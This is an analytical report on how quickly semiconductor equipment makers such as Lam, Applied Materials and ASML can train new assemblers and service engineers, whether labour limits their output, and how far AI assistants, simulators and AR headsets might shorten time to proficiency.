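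Lam's whole workforce is growing at a pace that would be hard to sustain if its jobs took long to learn. Lam Research's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) reports that it added about 1,900 people in the September 2026 quarter, mostly to factory and field teams, and reached 24,300. That is growth of 8.5% in three months, or almost 40% a year. If that rate continued and nobody left, Lam would have about 18 learners for every 100 competent employees if recruits took six months to become competent, and about 63 if they took 18 months. Lam probably couldn't train that many without a serious loss of quality, but one quarter is too short to show whether it will need to slow down.

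### What a first shipment proves

By the time Lam shipped its first modules from Batu Kawan, the plant had obtained the right parts, assembled them and tested the modules to a standard Lam was willing to release. Most of its workers had been there for less than a year, and even the first employees, who started in August 2020, had been there for only about 13 months. So people can learn to build a module in about a year or less, provided they have help.

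How much help the local staff had matters a lot. Visiting experts could have built the first modules while the local staff watched. Lam could also have started with a simple module that its other factories knew well, and allowed several times the normal hours. The modules may also have gone to another Lam factory for final assembly and testing. Lam hasn't published what it shipped, who built it or how long it took.

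A far more informative date would be the first month in which local staff built modules in the normal time without help from visiting staff. No toolmaker seems to have announced that date for any site.

At the opening, Archer planned for Lam to keep hiring and working with local suppliers to increase output over the next six to 12 months, according to MIDA's *Lam Research launches Penang manufacturing facility with RM1 billion investment* (2021). Archer appears to have expected people who joined that summer to be adding output within a year. This fits the guess that an assembler takes three to nine months to be able to build one type of module with little supervision, but it would also fit 11 months. Some of the extra output could have come from existing staff.

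### Why a ramp time is not a training time

Companies build, hire, find suppliers and train at the same time. Suppose a factory takes 15 months to build and an assembler takes six months to train. If the company hires assemblers nine months after construction starts and trains them at another site, they are ready when the building opens, and their training doesn't delay production. If it hires them on opening day, production starts six months later, even though they learn equally fast.

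ASML's plan for New Taipei resembles the first case, since its engineers were to train abroad while the site was being built. Halving their six months of training might save a lot of money, but it would open the site sooner only if the building was ready before the full six months were up.

A ramp time does set an upper limit on learning. If the last people a plant needs join h months after construction starts and take L months to learn their jobs, the plant cannot reach its planned output before month h + L. If it gets there in month R, then

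L ≤ R − h.

For Batu Kawan, h is about 19, because Lam planned to have 600 people there by the end of 2021. If the plant had reached its planned output by May 2025, when Archer reported significant output, R is at most 60 and the last recruits took no more than 41 months to learn their jobs. Few people would have expected them to take longer. If Lam hired more people after 2021, h is larger and the limit is lower, but nobody outside the company can calculate the new limit.

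The limit is loose because it is unknown how much of the 41 months was due to demand and suppliers. Archer wanted the supply chain to follow Lam to Malaysia, which takes time because each supplier has to show that its parts are good enough. A warehouse opened in 2024, which suggests that getting parts to the line also needed attention nearly three years after the site opened.

A proper estimate of learning time would need a plant with a finished building, reliable suppliers and more orders than it could fill, because the delay between hiring people and getting the extra output would then be mostly learning. The Tampines plant might come close to allowing this over the next few years if Applied Materials published its monthly output and headcount.

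### A new location or an extension?

Batu Kawan and Tampines are the best available pair for comparing a new location with an extension, because they are similar in size and both are in Southeast Asia.

| | Lam, Batu Kawan | Applied Materials, Tampines |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier manufacturing in the country | None | Largest site outside the US |
| Staff before the plant opened | 8, a year earlier | More than 2,000 across Singapore |
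| Floor area | 800,000 sq ft | About 700,000 sq ft |
| Cost | About $225 million | $500 million |
| Start of construction to opening | 15 months | 3.5–4.5 years, if it began in 2022 |
| Output at opening | First modules, at about that time | Volume production |
| Hiring | More than 600 planned within 5 months of opening | About 1,000 over several years |

Applied Materials' extension looks much faster than Lam's site when measured from the opening, because it was already in volume production by then and Lam still had years to go. But Lam held its opening ceremony at about the time of its first shipments, while Applied Materials waited until production was well under way. Lam had shipped modules 16 months after starting construction, and at the same stage Applied Materials was probably still more than two years from its opening.

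Applied Materials may have built faster than the gap suggests, because the Tampines site may have started operating long before the ceremony. The company also spent more than twice as much per square foot, so the building and its equipment may have been more complicated. It probably broke ground shortly before the downturn and would have had little reason to rush. ASML spent three years on its much smaller Hwaseong campus, which suggests that Lam's 15 months was unusually quick.

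An extension should still be easier to staff, because Applied Materials can put beginners next to people who have built the same tools for years, and move some of those people into the new building on the first day. Lam had to bring that experience to Penang from other countries during a pandemic. The advantage probably saves several months early in a ramp, but the two plants differ in too many other ways to tell how many.

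Experienced people nearby help only if they know the product. ASML has thousands of employees and two factories in Taiwan, yet it planned to send the engineers for its New Taipei site to the Netherlands or Connecticut for six months. Even for an extension, a company may have to train people abroad if the site has never made the product.

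## Is a lack of trained people what limits toolmaking output today?

A lack of trained people probably isn't limiting ASML's output yet. In 2026 the company has raised output faster than it could have trained new staff, and its managers talk about assembly space and the time each machine takes, not about a shortage of people. That could change by 2028. Engineers who service EUV machines are the most likely to be in short supply, because they take the longest to train and the number of machines they look after is growing quickly.

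### What ASML plans to build

ASML expects to ship about 65 low-NA EUV machines, the standard type, in 2026, according to the *Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) of its July call with investors. It plans to make about 30% more in 2027 and was looking into another 30% in 2028. It has the same growth in mind for immersion machines, its most advanced type of DUV. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* converts the percentages into machines:

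| Machines per year | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-NA EUV | 48 or slightly fewer | 65 | 85 | 110, perhaps a dozen more |
| Immersion DUV | About 130 | 130 | 170 | 220 |

The figure of 48 comes from Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿* and probably includes a few High-NA machines. That would explain why ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said the rise to 65 was more than 50% in the *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), although 65 is only 35% more than 48.

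Demand has grown faster than these plans. In April, Fouquet told shareholders that ASML would do everything it could to avoid becoming the chip industry's bottleneck. ASML was then planning at least 60 low-NA machines for 2026 and at least 80 for 2027, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). In July he said the higher targets would meet demand. By October he expected supply to fall short in 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). ASML had not cut its plans, so the shortfall came from customers wanting more machines.

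ASML is considering making perhaps a dozen more EUV machines a year by 2028, according to the Reuters article *Analysis-ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* on KSL's website. It is also holding off on orders for 2029 and 2030 until it knows how many machines it can deliver. TSMC, its largest customer, said in July that it did not expect equipment supply to constrain its expansion, so other chipmakers may feel the shortage first.

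### Getting more machines out of the same buildings

ASML began building its second large campus in Eindhoven on 8 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026), and does not expect to use the first phase until 2029. All the growth to 110 machines therefore has to come from existing buildings.

Roger Dassen, the finance chief, explained how in the July call (full text in Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). ASML is finding another place for the prototypes and research tools that occupy some of the cabins where it assembles and tests complete machines, so that every cabin can produce machines for customers. It is also reducing cycle time, so that each machine leaves its cabin sooner.

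The number of machines a factory can make in a year is its number of cabins divided by the years each machine occupies one. To go from 65 to 110 machines a year with the same cabins, ASML would have to cut the time each machine spends in a cabin by 41%, or by 29% if clearing out the prototypes gave it 20% more cabins. (The 20% is only an illustration, since ASML hasn't said how many cabins it can free.) Space must be fairly tight, even though Fouquet told investors "We have the space", because a company with plenty of empty cabins would not need to move its prototypes.

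Whether shorter cycle times need more people depends on how ASML achieves them. If it adds a night shift, a machine leaves the cabin sooner but takes the same hours of work, so building 69% more machines takes about 69% more assemblers and testers. If it removes unnecessary tests or repairs, each machine takes less work. With 20% fewer hours per machine, ASML would need about 35% more staff for the same increase in output. It could also save time by eliminating waits for parts, which requires no extra work. ASML has not said how much time it expects each method to save.

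Drop shipments, which send modules straight to the customer, also save cabin time, but they move part of the work from the factory to the field.

### What managers say the limit is

On the July call, Fouquet and Dassen discussed cabins, cycle time, suppliers and uncertain demand, but not a shortage of staff. Fouquet said the main question was "the speed at which we need to execute". That could include hiring and training, but he credited the supply chain, the factories and the installation teams with the higher output so far. Analysts asked repeatedly about cleanrooms and suppliers, and none asked whether ASML had enough technicians.

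This is moderate evidence that people are not the main constraint. Managers who expected a labour shortage to limit sales would have good reason to warn investors, though they might describe it vaguely as a problem of "execution".

In October, Fouquet said that ASML's suppliers, including Zeiss, which makes its optics, were not the limiting factor. That leaves ASML's own space, methods and people as possible limits, which makes a labour shortage a little more plausible. However, suppliers did limit output of immersion machines in the first half of 2026, because ASML had told Zeiss in 2025 to prepare for far fewer than customers turned out to want. A shortage of parts can also result from a shortage of trained people at one of ASML's 5,100 suppliers.

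Space in customers' fabs was another limit. In January, ASML expected its 2026 sales to depend mainly on how quickly chipmakers finished their new fabs. More installers would not help a chipmaker that has no room for another machine.

Short-term changes in output may be better evidence than what managers say. ASML sold 86 new lithography systems in the second quarter of 2026 and 113 in the third, an increase of 31%. A recruit hired in July could hardly have built or installed anything alone by September, so the extra work must have come from existing staff, including some who were finishing their training. Sales can also jump when a company delivers machines it built earlier, and the recovery in optics helped, but ASML's staff evidently had some spare capacity.

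### Sales have grown much faster than headcount

ASML's sales more than doubled between 2020 and 2025, while its headcount rose by 57%. Since 2024 the difference has been even greater.

| | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | €14.0 billion | €28.3 billion | €32.7 billion | €44–45 billion expected |
| Employees at year end | 28,073 | About 44,000 | 44,175 | Not yet published |
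| Sales per employee | €0.50 million | €0.64 million | €0.74 million | About €1.0 million if headcount is unchanged |

ASML's sales are growing faster than the physical work of building its machines, so this doesn't show that ASML can grow with barely any more people. Most of the low-NA machines it sold in 2025 were a faster model at a much higher price, as Dassen explained at the January press conference (Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). In 2026, sales should rise by about 36%, but the combined number of EUV and immersion machines will rise by only about 10%, from roughly 178 to 195. If an EUV machine takes three times as much work as an immersion machine, which is a guess, the work of building them will grow by 19%.

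Upgrades also raise sales without adding machines. ASML expects revenue from service and upgrades to grow by around 50% in 2026. In an interview published with its July results, ASML (2026) said many upgrades are largely software and take little machine time. Upgrades probably need less labour per euro than a new machine, although field engineers have to install some of them.

Headcount growth also understates the growth in experienced staff. Many of ASML's employees were still learning at the end of 2022, after the hiring boom. If hiring was even within each year and 4% of staff left annually, the number of employees with at least 18 months' experience rose from about 28,000 at the end of 2022 to about 41,000 at the end of 2025. That is an increase of about 44%, while total headcount rose by 13%.

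ASML may thus be benefiting from people it hired during the last boom. If so, flat headcount in 2025 shows that ASML had already trained many of the people it needed, not that trained people are unimportant. Any such benefit will fade, because almost everyone who joined in 2022 and stayed is now experienced.

### Why ASML cut jobs while it was growing

In January 2026, ASML announced a plan to cut about 1,700 jobs, nearly 4% of its workforce. This could still be consistent with a shortage of trained people, because the cuts mainly affected managers and support staff in its technology and IT organisations, most of them in the Netherlands, according to Evertiq's *ASML plans 1,700 job cuts despite record 2025 result and strong outlook* (2026). ASML wanted to simplify decisions by assigning most engineers to a specific product or module. The 1,700 is a net figure that accounts for some new engineering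 jobs ASML planned to create.

At the press conference, Fouquet said the changes were mostly in development and engineering, and that ASML would add jobs in manufacturing and customer service during the year. ASML had previously expanded its research and development team substantially, but in July Dassen said the existing team was large enough for an ambitious programme.

The cuts show that ASML thought it had too many managers, but they show little about its supply of technicians, because a former development manager could not simply take over from a certified EUV service engineer. Outsiders can't tell how many people ASML has added in its factories and in the field until it reports headcount by department.

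### Builders and service engineers face different demands

A toolmaker's need for assemblers, testers and installers depends on how many machines it ships each year, while its need for service engineers depends on how many machines are in use. Annual shipments and the number of machines in use can grow at very different rates.

For example, suppose ASML starts with its installed base of about 5,000 lithography machines and two support staff for each. It ships 535 machines in the first year, as many as it sold in 2025, and shipments grow by 30% in each of the next two years, then stay flat. Suppose also that no machine retires, which is only a slight exaggeration given how long ASML's machines last.

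| Year | Machines shipped | Machines in use at year end | Builders and installers (first year = 100) | Service staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 535 | 5,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 696 | 5,696 | 130 | 11,400 |
| 3 | 904 | 6,600 | 169 | 13,200 |
| 4 | 904 | 7,504 | 169 | 15,000 |

The need for builders rises by 30% a year, but the need for service staff rises by only 14 to 16%. In the fourth year, ASML needs no additional builders but still needs 1,800 more service staff, the same increase as the year before. A boom in shipments therefore puts pressure on the factory first and on service for much longer. If shipments kept growing by 30% a year, the installed base would eventually grow at that rate too.

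The real ASML would probably need somewhat different numbers, because it has announced 30% growth for only two types of machine, and new EUV machines need more attention than old DUV ones. Faster machines also help. ASML expects 30% more low-NA machines in 2027 to provide about 45% more wafer capacity, so each field engineer would support about 12% more capacity if the number of engineers per machine stayed the same.

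### Can ASML train people fast enough?

The earlier growth formula can also give the longest training time that would still let a workforce grow at the required rate g:

T = ln(1 + cg/(g + a))/g.

As before, c is the number of learners for each competent employee and a is the share of staff who leave each year. The table uses c = 0.2 and a = 4.1%, which is ASML's attrition rate. For EUV, it also uses a guess that customers had 300 machines in use at the end of 2025. Adding 65 machines would increase that number by 22%.

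| Staff | Growth needed per year | Longest training time that allows it | Likely training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assemblers | 30% | 7 months | 3–9 months |
| Test technicians | 30% | 7 months | 6–18 months |
| Service engineers, all machines | 14% | 13 months | Varies by machine |
| Service engineers, EUV | 22% | 9 months | 12–24 months |

A shortage of assemblers is unlikely to be a serious problem, because ASML can probably train them about as fast as it needs them, especially if each machine takes less work than before. If the hours per machine fell by 10% a year, ASML would need only 17% more assemblers a year and could keep up even if each one took 11 months to train. It is less clear whether ASML can train test technicians fast enough.

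Training time looks like a much tighter constraint in EUV service. If training takes 18 months, as ASML published in 2020, a workforce that relied on its own EUV engineers as mentors could not grow by 22% a year. This result depends heavily on c, the number of learners each competent engineer can support. If c doubled, the longest training time that allows such growth would rise from nine months to about 17, close to ASML's 18. A higher c is plausible for a year or two because of the people hired in 2022.

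ASML can also move engineers from DUV to EUV. It would have to replace them on DUV machines, but those should be easier to learn. A company with thousands of service engineers has more options than the formula includes, and it can hire early, as ASML has been doing in Taiwan.

In January, Dassen said that, to prepare for much higher volumes, ASML had already put in place everything that takes longer than 12 to 18 months to arrange. He probably meant buildings and equipment. But training an EUV engineer also takes longer than that, so ASML should be training in 2026 many of the people it will need in 2028.

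### How serious is the wider labour shortage?

The best-known evidence for a shortage is an estimate that the United States will lack 59,000 to 146,000 technicians and engineers by 2029. SEMI (2026), the chip industry's trade association, cites the estimate without naming its source, but the range appears to be one that the consultancy McKinsey published in 2024. The range is wide and covers the whole chip industry, most of which does not build tools. It is also a forecast, so it can't show that toolmakers are short of people today.

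SEMI has a stake in the problem too, since its foundation certifies technicians and endorses training courses. Still, toolmakers do compete with fabs for the same people. The chipmakers Micron, GlobalFoundries and Intel and the toolmakers Tokyo Electron and Onto Innovation all helped SEMI identify the skills for its new equipment maintenance certificate. It tests electrical, mechanical and pneumatic skills, which are useful for maintaining almost any tool. A new fab that hires many such technicians therefore makes it harder for the toolmakers that serve it to recruit.

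ASML assembles most of its EUV machines in Veldhoven, so a shortage of American technicians would mainly slow its installation and service work in the United States. A shortage could matter more to Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, which have larger American workforces. Yet Lam's rapid hiring in the September 2026 quarter suggests that it can find the people it needs, although the company has not reported how soon new hires become competent.

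In at least one prominent case, a company blamed a delay on a lack of skills. In July 2023, TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025, citing a lack of workers with the expertise to install equipment. Many of the missing workers were probably electricians and pipefitters who prepare a fab for its tools, and toolmakers' own engineers may have been available. But a delivered tool can't make chips until someone connects its gas lines, so a shortage of these workers can delay production even if toolmakers have enough engineers.

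If trained people become scarce, ASML's shipments may not show it. ASML could deliver all 110 machines in 2028 and still take longer to install and repair them, because its factory and its field teams depend on different people. At first, new machines would take longer to start production and broken ones would wait longer for an engineer, and chipmakers would notice these delays well before investors did.

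## How much could AI shorten people's training?

AI could plausibly shorten a new service engineer's path to proficiency by between 5% and a third. At Applied Materials, that would cut the present 190 days to 180 in the low case and 125 in the high case. These are rough estimates, because no toolmaker seems to have published a test of how AI affects how fast its people learn. The best experiments were done in customer support, software, schools and hospitals. AI usually improved beginners' performance immediately, but some of them learned less than they would have without it.

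### What better teaching has already achieved

Applied Materials was improving its training before it had much AI to use. In fiscal 2019, according to Training magazine, its engineers averaged 8.6 hours on preventive maintenance after training, down 30% from 12.3 before. Installation hours fell 17%, from 8.6 to 7.1. The company's averages for all work combined imply a fall of about 14%, which is less than the figure it stated.

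If the 14% figure is right and the mix of jobs stayed the same, the rest of the work must have improved by less than 14%. That work is presumably mostly repairs, so training seems to have helped least with the work that takes longest to learn.

The company's redesigned course shows a similar pattern. Training magazine reported that median labour hours fell by more than 50% after the course, while the average fell by just over 20%. The typical job therefore became much quicker, but the long jobs that make up most of the hours improved far less. Some of the longest jobs probably did get shorter, since the company also reported less variation.

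Repairs have improved since then, but only slightly per engineer. In fiscal 2024, a programme that used repair records to find each engineer's weak spots saved more than 100,000 hours of corrective maintenance, according to Training magazine. With about 9,000 engineers, that is roughly 11 hours each, or a day and a half of work that year.

None of these results comes from a proper experiment. Applied Materials doesn't say that it chose trainees at random or adjusted for experience. Engineers are usually faster at a job the tenth time than the first, whatever courses they have taken in between. Managers may also have sent their most promising people first. The company cannot train everyone at once, so for almost no cost it could assign the early places on a new course by lottery and compare those engineers with the ones still waiting.

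Simulators are promising for a different reason, which is that every trainee can have one, so nobody has to wait for a turn or for a machine to break. A trainee could practice handling a fault ten times in an afternoon, even if a fab sees it only twice a year. Israel Ne'eman of Applied Materials told Training magazine that a simulator costs 1,000 to 10,000 times less to run than a live tool. The company first built simulators to test its tools' control software. They reproduce the screens, warnings and faults that an engineer would see, and can replay data from past events.

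Ne'eman also said that students move from the simulator to the real tool without extra lessons, but the article gives no test results. His claim is plausible for operating a tool through its screen, though much less so for replacing a pump, which people can't learn to do on a screen.

### Beginners with an AI assistant

The best evidence on AI and inexperienced workers comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which studied 5,172 customer support agents at a company that sells business software. The company gave agents an AI assistant that suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Agents got it at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who did not yet. The work resembles fault-finding, since agents spent most of a roughly 40-minute chat working out what was wrong.

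With an AI assistant, customer support agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least experienced and least skilled improved by about 30%, while agents with more than a year in the job resolved no more than before and the quality of their work fell slightly. New agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate that took those without it eight to ten months to reach.

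Outages of the AI assistant allowed Brynjolfsson and colleagues to partly test whether the new agents had learned faster or were just copying good suggestions. During outages, agents who had used the assistant for a while still finished their chats faster than before they got it. The benefit was small after one month of use and larger after three, which suggests learning. Only agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start showed this benefit. However, outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and the chats during them may have been easier than usual.

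This is encouraging for toolmakers, but the agents only had to type. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on physical work. In the study, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks, randomly assigned to use either chatbots and the internet or the internet alone. About 5% of the chatbot group completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of the internet-only group, which is no real difference. The chatbot group did get somewhat further through the intermediate steps. Today's models are much better than those of mid-2025 and would probably give better advice, but novices would still need to learn to carry it out by hand.

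### Guidance in the line of sight

Augmented reality (AR) might help more with manual work, because a headset can show instructions on top of the real machine. For *WeldAR*, Xu, Purnamasari and colleagues (2026) built a headset into a welding helmet. It showed learners the torch's speed, angles and distance from the metal as they welded, and warned them when any of these drifted. Each of 24 novices trained both with the helmet and with videos. They welded better after the AR training than after the videos, even with the feedback turned off, so they had learned some of the physical skill.

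The trial used videos in place of an instructor, so it doesn't show that people learn better from a headset than from a good welder. The team also spent 26 months developing the system with a training organisation, for one basic kind of welding. Applied Materials has tens of thousands of tasks to cover, so it would have to prepare AR guidance with far less work per task, or choose its tasks carefully.

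A trial with emergency nurses may come closest to the situation of a new engineer facing an unfamiliar machine. In *Augmented Reality–Based Training for a Rapid Blood Transfusion Device Among Emergency Nurses*, Jang, Chai and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 42 nurses to learn a rarely used machine from either a headset or a printed manual.

| Median result | Headset | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Learning time | 18.2 minutes | 9.0 minutes |
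| Time to set up the machine | 3.7 minutes | 9.9 minutes |
| Time for the whole procedure | 5.8 minutes | 13.6 minutes |
| Competency score out of 100 | 90 | 70 |
| Requests for help | 0 | 2 |

The headset group spent nine more minutes learning and then finished about eight minutes faster. If the advantage lasted, they would make up for the extra learning time by the second use. But the nurses took the test soon after training, whereas an engineer may have to remember a procedure for a year before she needs it. The headset was also compared with a manual, which is easy to improve on.

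Older trials of virtual reality and augmented reality (AR) training for maintenance and assembly had mixed results. *Potential of digital technologies in counteracting long-standing deficits in hemodialysis machine training* summarises three of them. In one, 36 people learned to maintain a dosing pump, and those who trained in virtual reality took longer and made more errors than those who watched a video or trained in pairs. In another, with 30 people, AR training for an assembly task was slower than paper instructions but led to fewer errors. In the third, with 20 people, the results favoured AR.

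Taken together, such studies show a benefit of about 0.6 standard deviations, according to *Toward a Full-Stack Framework for Industrial Augmented Reality* (2026). That would put the average AR-trained learner ahead of roughly 73% of conventionally trained learners. Most were small laboratory studies, and few checked whether people remembered the skill or could use it on a different task.

AR guidance can also be useful without teaching anything. In *Multi-Camera AR Guidance System for Surgical Instrument Handling and Assembly* (2026), 29 scrub nurses assembled instruments faster with AR than with a paper manual. The nurses who benefited had used the instruments fewer than about four to six times. By that standard, most engineers at toolmakers would remain beginners at rare repairs for years, so even experienced engineers might want an AR headset for those repairs.

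### Do people who lean on AI learn less?

People often learn less when AI gives them the answer. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with a programming library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant for the tasks, and everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The AI group finished the tasks in about 23 minutes and the others in 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

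The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. That is worrying for toolmakers because diagnosing faults is the hardest part of a service engineer's job. Developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned more.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. Developers who asked it to explain things, or who generated code and then made sure they understood it, averaged between 65% and 86%. Those who handed it the work or the debugging averaged between 24% and 39%. However, each group had only a few people, and they chose their own approach. Those who asked for explanations may simply have been more curious.

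Larger trials also found a loss, though sometimes a small one. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people an AI assistant for a set of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of the remaining problems and the control group solved 74%. How the researchers excluded weak participants probably exaggerated that gap. They corrected this in a second experiment, where the AI group solved 71% and the control group 77%. People who mostly asked the AI for answers scored 65%, while those who asked for hints scored 76%, almost the same as the control group.

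The strongest evidence that an AI tool's design affects learning comes from a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students, summarised in Fan's *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026). Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in the later exam. Students whose chatbot gave hints and withheld solutions did 127% better in practice, with no detectable loss in the exam. The researchers chose who got which version, so the difference can't be due to more curious students choosing the one with hints.

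Some people who study with AI still do better after they lose access to it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), one study session without AI raised test scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI added roughly another quarter of a standard deviation. A smaller gain remained a week later. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, may help reconcile these results. It found that people's later performance depended more on how much of the reasoning they still did themselves than on how often they asked for help.

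A toolmaker could therefore avoid most of the loss by having its AI ask the learner for a diagnosis before giving its own. But customers lose a lot of money while a lithography machine is stopped, so nobody will want a beginner to spend half an hour working towards an answer that the assistant already has. On a live machine, the AI will probably give answers. Hints belong in the simulator, where a learner's mistakes do almost no harm. A company that skipped simulator practice because its engineers had a good assistant could end up with people who never learned to diagnose.

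### Physical work on rare faults

A repair requires both knowledge and manual skill, and AI seems to help much more with the knowledge. *Augmented Reality in Surgical Training* describes a trial in which trainees learned to connect a patient to a heart-lung support machine. In the more complex of two procedures, AR instructions reduced the number of errors caused by not knowing what to do from 53 to 18, but errors in handling the equipment did not change. The welding trial shows that AR can improve handling too, but that system measured the learner's movements continuously. A headset that only displays the next step would probably not improve how someone fits a delicate part inside a vacuum chamber.

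Rare faults are a problem for AI as well as for people, but at a different scale. In the customer support study, the assistant cut the time spent on moderately rare problems by about 14%, compared with about 10% for the most common ones, which agents already knew, and 11% for the rarest. It made no suggestion when it had too little data on a topic.

If each machine has a particular fault once every four years, an engineer may wait years to practise the repair, but across 1,000 machines of the same type the fault would occur 250 times a year. An AI that could read all the service records would have plenty of examples, provided engineers wrote down what they did. They often leave out tacit knowledge, such as how tight a fitting should feel.

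New machines have no such archive. ASML's *Financial performance* records sales of only six High-NA machines in 2024 and 2025 combined. Any one fault would have occurred on those six machines at most about three times in two years. At least initially, AI will therefore probably help least with new machines, which are also the ones the fewest people have experience with.

### What toolmakers use now

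Toolmakers already use AI and AR in service and training, but they report little about the results. ASML's engineers use AI in the field to make preventive maintenance more efficient. ASML also has a diagnostic system that searches error logs and service records for the cause of a fault. In early pilots with the French company Mistral AI, the system identified certain faults more than 70% faster than before and as accurately as engineers, ASML (2026) reported. ASML doesn't say which faults these were or how long they used to take to identify. The result also doesn't show whether engineers who use the system get better at finding later faults.

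Applied Materials uses AI to select lessons. Employees choose a skill, take an initial assessment and get material meant to bring them to the next level. Some of the company's main online classes also adjust to what the learner already knows. This could save a lot of time for experienced recruits but very little for complete beginners.

KLA's service engineers train in AR with a life-size virtual model of the tool, which makes it easier to find parts that are hidden in the real one. According to KLA, they also wear headsets at customers' sites so that an expert elsewhere can see the tool and advise them. Remote advice may matter more than the virtual models, because one expert can help beginners in several countries on the same day. KLA hasn't published how either affects training time.

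AI might eventually take over some of the coaching too. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* reviewed three randomised trials with 281 medical students learning simulated surgery. AI tutors did about as well as human experts or better. However, surgical simulators measure every movement of the instruments, and an etch tool cannot yet track the work of the person repairing it in that way.

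### How 190 days could become 125

The total saving depends on how new engineers spend their time. Applied Materials doesn't publish this, so the following split is an assumption. Theory takes 50 days, enough for the web courses and about six and a half weeks of an eight- to ten-week course. Supervised practice takes 100 days, including the hands-on part of the course, the extra practice and routine work beside a mentor. The remaining 40 days, for learning to diagnose faults, are a guess.

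| Part of the path | Assumed now | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 50 days | 45 days (10% less) | 30 days (40% less) |
| Supervised practice | 100 days | 95 days (5% less) | 75 days (25% less) |
| Diagnosis | 40 days | 40 days (no change) | 20 days (50% less) |
| Total | 190 days | 180 days (5% less) | 125 days (34% less) |

The savings are also judgements, guided partly by the experiments. If AI helps people learn a quarter more in the same study time, they could learn the same amount in about 20% less time. For theory, the low case assumes half that saving, or about 10%. The high case assumes double, or about 40%, because adaptive lessons also let people skip what they already know.

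Practice is harder to speed up, because learners still need a machine, a mentor and something to repair. The high case assumes that simulators replace some of the time on real tools and that headsets let beginners do more without a mentor beside them. It also assumes that engineers practise diagnosis on many simulated faults, with hints from an AI. In the low case, engineers gain from seeing good diagnoses but lose as much by relying on them.

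In the low case, AI would save about ten days. Applied Materials cut its time to proficiency by that much in fiscal 2024 alone, so the saving would equal one more year of ordinary progress. But if engineers relied on AI so much that learning to diagnose took a quarter longer, the extra ten days would cancel the saving.

How the 190 days are divided has only a modest effect on the estimate. Applied Materials describes its general approach as 70% learning on the job, 20% learning from others and 10% formal training. If theory took only 10% of the 190 days, or 19 days, and practice made up the difference, the total would be about 182 days in the low case and 130 in the high case.

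If the same percentages applied to ASML's 18 months for EUV, engineers would become independent after 12 to 17 months. The upper part of that range is more likely, because independence probably requires more experience of real faults than Applied Materials' proficiency standard does, and ASML cannot increase how often faults occur on its customers' machines.

### Learning sooner or performing sooner?

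The estimate above is for engineers who could still do the work without AI. An engineer who always has an assistant could start doing useful work earlier, because she wouldn't need to remember everything it can tell her. If this cut theory to 25 days and diagnosis to 10, and practice took the 75 days of the high case, she would reach the required performance in 110 days. Even if theory and diagnosis took no time, she would still need the 75 days of practice. Customer support agents could go from eight months or more to two months because they had almost no manual work to learn.

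Applied Materials' proficiency score is based on repair records, so it cannot separate AI's effect on learning from its effect on repairs. If the company gave every new hire a good diagnostic assistant, their repairs would probably become faster and the reported time to proficiency would fall, even if nobody learned anything sooner. The fall might also understate the improvement, because the score compares engineers with colleagues who would have the assistant too. To find out what new hires had learned, the company could give them simulated faults to diagnose without AI after three and six months.

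A fab that needs its machines running mostly cares that new engineers can do repairs sooner, which they can as long as the AI assistant works and covers the fault. When it doesn't, someone has to take over, and the toolmaker also needs mentors who can tell when the assistant's advice is wrong. If new engineers only learn to follow the assistant, the toolmaker will have more people who can do routine repairs within a year or so, but few of them will be ready to replace the experts who now handle the harder ones.

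## Which of the learners' jobs could AI take over?

AI could probably take over much of the software work, recipe tuning and fault diagnosis at toolmakers within a few years, but only a small part of the assembly and repair. Robots already do some routine maintenance on etch tools, though engineers have to prepare the robots for each task. For most other physical work, the most likely arrangement is that a fairly new employee does the job while an AI with expert knowledge works out what needs doing.

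### Copying an expert

A toolmaker has to teach every new engineer separately, even when many colleagues already know the same thing. Once an AI model can diagnose faults on a particular tool, the company can run a copy in every fab that uses that tool. The copies don't need mentors, and they don't retire, which would help with old machines such as ASML's PAS 5500. But if the model misreads a sensor, it will do so in every fab, whereas engineers tend to make different mistakes from one another.

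The company therefore pays for the learning once for each skill and type of tool. Suppose it costs F to prepare a model for one type of tool and L to teach one person the same skill. Ignoring the cost of running the model, copying becomes cheaper than training when the number of learners exceeds

N = F/L.

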